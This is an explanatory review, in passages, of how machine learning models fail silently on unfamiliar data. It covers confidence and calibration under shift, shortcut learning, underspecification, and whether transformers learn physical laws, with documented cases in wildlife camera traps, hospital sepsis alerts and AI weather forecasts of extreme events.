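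The arrangement of the classes in the last layer also matters. Training tends to point the weights of different classes in evenly spread directions, which leaves large regions between classes where confidence is low. To test whether this helps, the researchers fixed the last-layer weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network around them. The AUROC for telling digits from clothing was 98.9% with evenly spread weights and 98.6% when the network learned the weights itself, but it dropped to between 69.5% and 73.6% with three uneven arrangements. Accuracy on the digits was always between 99.2% and 99.6%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost no difference between these networks.

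### Drift towards a constant answer

The strongest evidence against the common claim comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They propose that networks with many input values drift towards a constant answer as inputs become less familiar, whether they predict numbers or classes. They call this answer the *optimal constant solution* because it has the lowest average loss on the training data of any answer that ignores the input. For a classifier, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so each of ten equally common classes gets 10%. For a model that predicts a number with a margin of uncertainty, it is the average training answer with a wide margin.

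The researchers tested this on eight datasets. They showed networks trained on photographs sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects. Other tests used skin images from patients in different countries, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by different users. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a separate, simple classifier to tell each test set from the training data. Its average score is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if it can always tell them apart. They also measured how far the network's outputs were from the constant answer. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the outputs were to that answer. The trend held for images and text, for three loss functions, and for both convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs.

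Kang and colleagues also traced the cause inside networks for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers weakened. They propose that training tunes each layer to a narrow set of patterns. An unfamiliar input falls partly outside that set, so each layer passes on less of it, leaving mostly the *biases*, the constants that a layer adds whatever the input is. They calculated the output for a late layer that received no signal, and it was close to the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same weakening on sketches and renditions.

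The models that predicted a margin of uncertainty predicted a wider margin as the shift grew, which would not happen if the outputs were simply getting smaller.

This is good evidence of a general tendency, but only about averages. A model's outputs on a test set can move closer to the constant answer on average while its confidence on many of the images stays at 99%. The Amazon result, one of the eight, is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified in order to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident on their mistakes even when the data are familiar, so this selection may account for some of the drift.

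They also report two cases in which the drift did not occur. In one, they altered digits with an adversarial method, which deliberately changes an image to mislead the network. The outputs moved away from the constant answer, and the features became larger instead of smaller. The other case was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant answer, but scattering random bright and dark pixels over them (*impulse noise*) moved the estimates away from it, towards higher ages. The researchers are not sure why, but they suspect the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, and the noise made the skin look uneven.

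The constant answer can also be confident. In the classification benchmarks, it usually spreads the probability over many classes. But if 95% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, the constant answer is "healthy" with 95% confidence. A network whose output drifted all the way to that answer would give high confidence on the scans it could not interpret.

Even when confidence falls, the decision changes only if someone has built the system to respond. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, a penalty of 4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. A standard classifier that always picked its most likely class almost never abstained, however unfamiliar the images were. They compared it with a network trained to predict the reward of each possible action. On unfamiliar images, this network's predictions drift towards a constant, which with ten classes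 is an expected reward of −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains more. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. The comparison is a little unfair to the standard classifier, because an engineer could add a confidence threshold to it. With these rewards, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

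### When unfamiliar inputs produce strong features

The size of the features reconciles these findings with the theorem that confidence approaches 100% as an input is scaled up. Scaling up an image of a dog scales up its features roughly in proportion. If they double, the logits of 1 and 4 become 2 and 8, and confidence rises from 95% to 99.8%. Most unfamiliar photographs produce smaller features, so confidence falls.

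Unfamiliar inputs are dangerous when they still activate the learned features. For example, the noise in the speckled faces made the age network's features larger. Pearce and colleagues give another example from a network trained on three kinds of clothing. A handwritten digit produced features of length 5.8 and a confidence of 100%, while a piece of clothing from the training classes produced features of length 5.4 and the same confidence. Neither measure showed that the digit was outside the training classes.

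To find out which problem is more common, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on each of five standard image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. A score based on the softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 88.4%, while a score that measured how unusual the features were averaged 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to flaws in softmax confidence, such as confidence that keeps rising beyond the training classes. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, the gap to a perfect 100%, to *feature overlap*, in which familiar and unfamiliar images produce the same features.

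The networks vary widely around these averages. Softmax accounted for a loss of 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5 in the network trained on clothing, compared with 2.0 and 17.5 in the one trained on CIFAR-100. The overlap figures also include any loss from weaknesses in the score that measured unusual features, so they may be too high. Still, they suggest that the theorem describes the less common problem on these benchmarks.

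Training first on more varied data seems to reduce the overlap. Pearce and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on one of five smaller collections: satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean plants. With the other four as unfamiliar data, the softmax score reached an average AUROC of 99.5%, and the overlap almost disappeared. Part of this improvement may come from an easier test, since satellite images and pets differ more than two sets of small object photographs do. The researchers also warn that softmax confidence may work less well when the unfamiliar data is something other than an unrelated dataset.

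### Does confidence keep pace with accuracy?

Unlike a house number, a dog photographed in fog still has a correct label in CIFAR-10. On images like this, a well-calibrated model's confidence should fall along with its accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and co-workers, which showed that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shift. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), however, the well-calibrated newer models, such as the Vision Transformer, were also less affected by shift than earlier ones.

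Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested whether the trend had continued by comparing three recent image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet. Their shifted data included 19 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity and two further sets of real photographs. On the original test images, the recent models were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), but its calibration error was higher (0.094 against 0.038).

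Under shift, the order reversed. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same classes, the calibration error of the recent models fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older models rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. The recent models improved partly because two errors cancelled out. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy in every model, and the recent models started out underconfident. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time at an average confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers these to 76% and 73%. Its calibration gap shrinks from nine points to three, even though it makes ten more mistakes per hundred images and its confidence falls by only four points.

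Correcting the original underconfidence can therefore do harm. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary test images from 0.094 to 0.016, but under the most severe corruption it made EVA's error 0.034 worse than it was without scaling. Hekler and colleagues also found that the ImageNet results did not carry over to four medical image datasets, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether they were old or new.

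Models that match images to text can be underconfident instead. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), ordinary classifiers typically become somewhat overconfident under shift, whereas the raw similarity scores of CLIP and SigLIP, two widely used examples of image-text models, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes. These probabilities are no more useful as a warning than overconfident ones, because they are low on easy images too. *D-TPT* (2025) reports that a method that adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each new image improved its average accuracy on eleven datasets but made its calibration worse.

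### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues ran one of the most detailed recent tests, using satellite and aerial images. They took 16 existing image models, eight of them pretrained on such images, and trained only a new final layer for each task. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean images, the satellite models and the general-purpose ones were almost equally accurate and equally well calibrated. With cloud added, nearly all of them became overconfident.

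| | Clean images | Cloud, level 3 | Cloud, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, all models | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Calibration error, satellite models | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Calibration error, general-purpose models | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Largest possible gain from dropping 10% of answers | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |

The researchers also let the models abstain on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. On clean data, this made the remaining answers more accurate. As the shift grew, the gain shrank to zero, and for a few models it became slightly negative. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention can't filter out errors that a model makes with confidence.

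Some of that decline is arithmetic, as the last row of the table shows. If a model gets 15 of 100 answers right and drops ten wrong ones, its accuracy rises only from 15% to 16.7% (15 of 90). Even perfect confidence scores would have helped very little at that point, because the models needed to abstain on most of the images, not just a tenth.

A second measure avoids this problem. It compares a model's ranking of its answers with the best possible ranking at the same accuracy, over all rates of abstention. A score of zero is perfect. The average score rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud level 3 and 0.201 at level 5. A random ranking would score about −a · ln(a), where a is the accuracy, which gives 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 for the three accuracies in the table. By this rough calculation, the models' rankings were a quarter of the way from perfect to random on clean images, halfway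 at level 3, and about 70% of the way at level 5. Confidence still carried some information under heavy cloud, but much less than on clean images.

The satellite models' inner workings fit the account of features that stay strong. Their features changed less under corruption than those of the general-purpose models, yet lost just as much of the information needed for the task. In about 14% of their test answers, the features changed a lot and the model gave a wrong label with more than 90% confidence, compared with 6% for the general-purpose models. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the final layer's confidence stays high because the features hardly change, but they present this as a hypothesis, since the two groups of models also differ in size, design and training method. One satellite model, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its features changed little. The corruptions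 were artificial, and the researchers did not test fully retrained models.

Calibration on clean images did not predict which models would be best calibrated on cloudy ones. Swin-Tiny and Prithvi had the two highest calibration errors on clean images, 0.064 and 0.062. At cloud level 3, Swin-Tiny's error was 0.09, the lowest of all 16 models, and Prithvi's was 0.59.

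## How does a narrow mapping differ from the skill it imitates?

A narrow model can perform a task well without the general ability a person would need for it. Training rewards correct outputs on the training examples, and usually many different rules produce those outputs. Some are the rules the engineers intended, while others work only as long as new data resemble the old. Both kinds get the same score on an ordinary test, and a rule that no longer fits the data still returns an answer in the usual way.

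### Performance and ability

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) points out that people take good chess as a sign of intelligence because nobody is born knowing how to play. A person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn the game, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. But this inference depends on how the player acquired the skill, and a program that acquired it in another way may have no such ability.

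Researchers once expected chess programs to need the abilities people use to play. In 1973, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed some of these, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through possible moves. According to Chollet, its designers had learned how to build a chess program, and neither that knowledge nor the program applied to anything except similar board games.

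Training data can also take the place of general ability. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. Storing more situations would raise its score, and with enough of them it could master any video game, but it would still handle anything new by copying the nearest stored case. His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below that level found ways within days to beat it reliably.

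Chollet grades systems by how new a situation they can handle:

- *Local generalisation* covers new examples from a known population. A classifier that has learned from many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can label other photographs of the same kind.
- *Broad generalisation* covers a wide category of tasks, including situations that the system's makers did not foresee. A household robot would need it to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
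- *Extreme generalisation* covers entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. His only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

In 2019, François Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems fell short of broad generalisation, though he wrote this before today's large language models. A narrow model's high test score is evidence only of local generalisation, because the test examples come from the training distribution.

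### Several rules, one score

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails on different data, where the intended rule would still work. They demonstrate this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right, so at least two rules fit every picture, one based on shape and one based on position.

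| Picture | Answer by shape | Answer by position |
|---|---|---|
| Star, top right | Star | Star |
| Star, bottom left | Star | Star |
| Moon, top left | Moon | Moon |
| Moon, bottom right | Moon | Moon |
| Moon, top right (new) | Moon | Star |

Suppose each rule gives the correct label a probability of 99% on every training picture. Both then have a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 per picture, so training to reduce the loss doesn't separate them. Both also score 100% on test pictures from the same collection. A third rule, counting white pixels, also works, because the moons were smaller than the stars. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned the position rule. People would normally go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is what matters.

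Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to label them partly by the grass and then fail to recognize a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that might label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Larger datasets rarely remove such patterns, because most of their cows are on grass too.

Shortcuts also occur in models that control machines. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) discusses driving models that learn from recordings of expert drivers. A driver usually keeps doing the same thing from one moment to the next, so a model can match the recordings closely by copying the previous action. Models that receive the recent past as well as the current view often score better on recorded driving but fail badly on the road. A car with such a model may stop at a red light and stay there after it turns green.

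Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats navigated a maze, apparently by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The experimenters had first assumed that the rats solved the problem as a person would. People make the same assumption about networks, so Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance.

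### What decides between the rules

When the data do not determine which rule a network learns, its design and training do. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives input from every part of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, would not have learned the position shortcut. Training also tends to produce simple functions.

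Wen and colleagues showed that a small change to a formula can greatly change its results outside the training range. They generated 1,000 training points from the formula 1.5x⁵ + 2x, with some random noise, for x between 0 and 1. In that range, the formula 1.5x⁴ + 2x gives almost the same results, differing by at most about 0.12, which is roughly the size of the noise. At x = 2, however, the first formula gives 52 and the second gives 28.

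The researchers trained the same small network three times. Each version received x and a second number, which was zero in one version, x⁴ in another and x⁵ in the third. The second number added no new information, because x determines it. All three versions fitted the training range about equally well, with a typical error of 0.1, but they behaved very differently for x between 1 and 2.

| Additional input | Error from the true formula (x⁵), 1 to 2 | Error from the other formula (x⁴), 1 to 2 |
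|---|---|---|
| Zero | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| x⁴ | 9.1 | 0.26 |
| x⁵ | 0.24 | 9.1 |

Outside the training range, the network without a hint was far from both formulas. The network given x⁵ as a hint followed the true formula closely. The one given x⁴ followed the wrong formula just as closely, even though all its training answers came from the true one. A test between 0 and 1 would hardly have distinguished the three networks.

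*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate (β) and the number of days a person stays infectious (D). Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference.

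Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1, or about 10% a day. A transmission rate of 0.2 with 10 infectious days fits this, because 0.2 − 1/10 = 0.1. So does a rate of 0.6 with 2 infectious days, because 0.6 − 1/2 = 0.1. Both versions match the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts 1.5%. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the predicted peak depended on the number of infectious days at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

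They found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. The networks' average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary images was a weak predictor of its rank on the pixelated ones.

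The networks also disagreed with each other more on unfamiliar pictures. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, two networks gave different labels to 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same classes. Networks of a larger type that had first trained on a much bigger collection disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet pictures and 9% of the ordinary ones.

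D'Amour and colleagues use these results to separate two explanations for failure. In the first, the training data favour a shortcut, because a model that uses it gets a better test score than one that does not. Identically trained networks should then fail in the same way. In the second, the data do not favour one solution over another, so chance determines which one each network learns, and the networks fail differently. Both explanations seem to apply here. Pixelation lowered accuracy by 56 points on average, far more than accuracy varied between networks. Most of the failure was therefore common to all 50, and the random seed explains only the differences between them.

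Simple linear models have the same problem as neural networks. The researchers also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure mainly from genetic data, each using a different selection of closely related genetic variants. All were about equally accurate for British people, who supplied the training data. Their accuracy for people from other backgrounds varied much more and correlated only weakly (0.135) with their accuracy for British people.

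### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a useful test of what a model has learned, because physicists know the underlying law. In the seventeenth century, Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton then explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

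In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions, to predict the next position. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps ahead.

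The researchers then *fine-tuned* the transformer (trained it further on a small amount of new data) to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the positions, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers.

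They ran this search on five samples of the predictions and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. Another took the sine of the distance plus 8,569.2 plus 1/m₁. None was close to Newton's law. For comparison, they used a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar training cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions all five times.

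The evidence suggests that the transformer's force predictions do not follow Newton's law or any other simple law. Vafa and colleagues go somewhat further than this evidence supports, concluding that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. They call the five samples different "galaxies", but each was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. If the predictions follow no simple law, a formula search may return a different result on each draw.

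Predicting the size of the force is also difficult because the force depends on the planet's mass. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so a model that sees only the orbit can't work out that mass. The researchers partly addressed this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does depend on both masses, and the search again returned a formula unlike Newton's.

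In a smaller experiment, three language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's full path and ten true force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their estimates for the other positions were poor, although their training data presumably covered Newton's law many times.

### The inductive bias probe

Failure on one new task could have many causes, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. Inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data allow several. The probe fine-tunes a trained network on many small new tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, such as the masses, positions and velocities of planets. It then checks whether the network generalises according to that state.

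The researchers' simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions. The network's input is a sequence of moves, such as "right" or "right, right, left". From position 1, both of these lead to the same state, position 2. For each new task, the researchers randomly assign the answer 0 or 1 to every position and fine-tune the network on 100 examples. If the network tracks position, it should usually give the same answer to two sequences that end in the same place. Over many tasks, it should also give different answers to sequences that end in different places about as often as the random assignment does.

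The probe therefore gives two scores, each with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. A network that answered 1 to everything would do perfectly on same-state pairs but fail on different-state pairs. The researchers also used the probe on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. The table compares transformers that had learned to predict moves with ones that started the new tasks from random weights.

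| Transformer | Same state, same answer | Different state, different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Line, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, random start | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, trained on moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The Othello transformer's top-ranked next move was legal 99.9% of the time. But after training on games, it was no better than a network with random weights at treating equivalent positions alike, and it was worse at telling different positions apart. Other designs did better on the line, including an LSTM, an older network that processes a sequence one step at a time, which scored 0.78 and 0.92.

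The Othello networks seem to have learned just enough about the board to predict legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reproduce the whole board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The transformer was also more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same moves (it scored 0.46 at telling them apart, compared with 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves).

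For the orbits, the researchers set 100 tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The scores call for caution, partly because they depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 and 0.36, and with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The network also clearly learned something useful about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned transformers to predict which player had more pieces, the one trained on games reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. The probe therefore shows that the network doesn't reliably rely on the board when it generalises from a few examples, not that it has no information about the board.

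### When a network does learn the law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit transformer failed because of its design. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own list of numbers, which were random at the start of training. The representations of two neighbouring points could therefore be as unrelated as those of two points on opposite sides of the solar system. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had reconstructed the layout of space only roughly. It therefore couldn't measure distance accurately, which it needed to do to calculate gravity accurately.

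They trained new transformers that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the inputs during training, so that small errors would not build up when the transformers predicted many steps ahead. Then they varied how many past positions the transformers could use. To find out what the transformers had learned, they checked whether a linear formula could recover various quantities from the transformers' internal numbers.

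With 100 past positions, they could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. This is because two successive positions show where the planet would go in a straight line but not how much gravity bends its path, so a network has to work out something very close to the force to predict the next position.

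This is good evidence that an ordinary transformer can learn to calculate a physical quantity that its training answers did not include. Vafa and colleagues cite a related result from 2023, in which Lemos and co-workers recovered the law of gravity from another kind of network, which was trained on orbital data and had Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

In both cases, the researchers knew the law in advance and chose a design to suit it. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because Newton's equations need only two. Their simulation was also simpler, since every star had the same mass. Finding the force inside a network doesn't prove the network would use it for a new task, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning tests. They suggest that a network that calculates forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they call this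 speculation.

The network with 100 positions had also learned a valid rule, that a single planet follows an ellipse around its star. An ellipse would be the wrong path for a spacecraft that fires its engine, whereas Newton's laws cover both cases. Yet this network predicted orbits more accurately than the one with two positions, because noise affects a fitted ellipse less than a step-by-step calculation of forces. An engineer choosing between the two by test score would have picked the one that had learned the less general rule.

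### Why a shortcut gives no warning

A shortcut computes its answer from a cue in the same way whether or not the cue still goes with the right answer. Suppose someone gives the star-and-moon network a moon at the top right. A bright shape in that corner indicated a star throughout training, and the cue is just as strong now, so the network's confidence should be no lower than it was for a star.

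A network's confidence usually drops on unfamiliar images, but it may not drop when a misleading cue still activates the network's features strongly. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty. The networks appear to have learned to respond to patterns typical of guitars, and the image contains those patterns without a guitar.

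A shortcut can also fail because its cue is missing. A cow on a beach has no grass around it, so a network that relies on grass may be less confident as well as wrong. A confidence threshold could catch some of these mistakes. It is much less likely to catch the mistake when the network labels a different animal "cow" because it is standing on grass.

Chance can also affect how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy on new data. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks that detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina and differ only in their random seed. The two had almost identical calibration on pictures from the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on pictures from a fifth type. No test on the first four would have shown which network's confidence to trust on the fifth.

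## What have silent failures looked like in practice?

Researchers have documented silent failures in wildlife photography, hospital care, weather forecasting, drug research and the board game Go. In each field, people found the errors by checking a model's answers against outside evidence. The wildlife and hospital cases involved the kind of data such models process in ordinary use. Researchers set up the conditions for most of the other tests, so those results show what can go wrong but not how often.

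### Wildlife cameras at new sites

A camera trap takes a picture whenever something moves in front of it, and a single project can produce far more pictures than biologists have time to sort. In *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to sort such pictures. They began with 6.3 million images from 18 studies in ten US states. Half showed cattle, so they limited each species to 100,000 images per location, which left 2.98 million. They trained the classifier on 90% of these to recognise 58 species or groups of species, as well as empty scenes. It correctly labelled 96.8% of the other 10%.

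The researchers then tried it on four collections from places that had supplied no training images.

| Collection | Images | First guess right | Right answer among top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan, Canada | 5,200 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Caltech, US | 218,147 | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| ENA24, US | 5,285 | 50.7% | 64.9% |
| Missouri, US | 5,008 | 36.3% | 65.2% |

Tabak and colleagues think the main cause is the background, because most such classifiers evaluate the whole picture and not just the animal. The background would then be a shortcut, like the grass behind the cows. Accuracy at new sites rose as they trained the network on more of the 18 studies, which supports this explanation. A second network had an easier task, which was only to detect whether a picture contained an animal, and it lost much less accuracy in new places. It scored 97.3% on held-back images and between 90.6%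 and 94.1% on images from South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand.

The software labels about 2,000 images a minute on a laptop and can write its first guess, with a confidence figure, into each image file. It would finish the Missouri collection in two and a half minutes and leave about 3,200 wrong labels in the same format as the right ones. The accuracy figures don't show whether confidence was lower on the wrong ones. Tabak and colleagues could count the errors because people had already labelled these collections. A biologist who uses the software to avoid labelling would have no existing labels to check against. An animal missing from the list of species poses the same problem as the airplane did for the cat-and-dog classifier. According to *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, this problem matters most in surveys meant to discover which species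 live at a site.

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) use the fall from 97% to 36% as evidence against benchmark scores in general. They argue that distance, angle, background and the other species present can combine in too many ways for any test collection to cover. They also cite work on the posture of birds in flocks, in which the models with the best benchmark scores were not the most accurate when people checked the results by hand.

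Their example is real but selective, because 36% was the worst of four results and the best was 91%. The test score was a fair guide to performance in Saskatchewan but a terrible one in Missouri, and no one could have told from the score alone which site would be which. Murray went beyond these results in comments to the press, giving her opinion that a wildlife model can work badly while seeming very sure of its conclusions, and may not alert the user (Geekweek's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie* reported the remark in Polish). University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think* includes a similar warning, also an expert opinion rather than a measurement, that people often fail to detect a failure until it has done extensive damage.

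### A sepsis alert that stayed quiet

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, built a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score is high. It developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

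*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC, the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model missed 44 of those, although it raised about 181 alerts.

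The failure was silent for the 44 patients because a low score produces no alert, so staff see the same thing as they do for a patient who is not in danger. The errors became known only when researchers outside the company compared the scores with what had happened to the patients. Unfamiliar patients may not explain the entire drop in AUROC, because the two evaluations also defined sepsis and its onset differently.

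### Storms stronger than any in training

FourCastNet is a weather model that learned from past weather and contains no physics equations. It takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. It produces weather maps without any confidence figure.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI weather model could predict storms stronger than any in its training data. Tropical cyclones have low air pressure at the centre, and the strongest have the lowest. The researchers took global weather data for 1979–2015 and removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). The removed samples made up a quarter of the data and included nearly all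 storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three grades. As a control, they trained another version after removing a random quarter of the data instead, which left strong storms in the training set. They trained each version five times from different starting weights.

The test storms were 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023. In almost all forecasts from the full and control versions, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, the level of a Category 5 storm, though about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. That version forecast a moderate Category 3 hurricane while "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate", as Sun and colleagues put it.

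A forecaster would have had little reason to doubt the model. It predicted storm paths about as well as the full version, and its scores for global weather and weaker storms were also similar. Forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treat agreement between the runs as a reason to trust the forecast. The 255 runs for Lee, from five networks and 51 starting conditions, agreed on the wrong forecast.

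A check against physics would not have exposed the model either. In a real cyclone, wind speed and pressure are in a known balance above the lowest layer of air. The forecasts from the version trained without strong storms broke this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, but the full version's forecasts broke it just as badly. Across all 20 storms, a few runs of the version without strong storms did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation became unstable and then broke down, which is easy to notice.

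When the researchers removed strong storms from only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the model did much better in that ocean, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in the other one. The training data always included storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but these did not help. Different processes drive those storms, and their winds relate differently to pressure. An engineer who only checked whether the training data contained a pressure of 970 hPa would have found that it did and wrongly concluded that Lee was a familiar input.

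Only the training data changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of that data unusually well. But it covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expected the result to apply to other AI weather models, but they lacked the resources to retrain those models in the same way.

### Does the same happen with record heat?

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared how three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) and HRES, the European weather centre's main physics-based model, forecast record-breaking weather. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a location broke the 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone.

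The AI models mostly beat HRES across all days, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking days at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated temperatures during hot ones, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature beat the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The models also tended to go wrong on the same events, so comparing their forecasts would not have been much of a safeguard.

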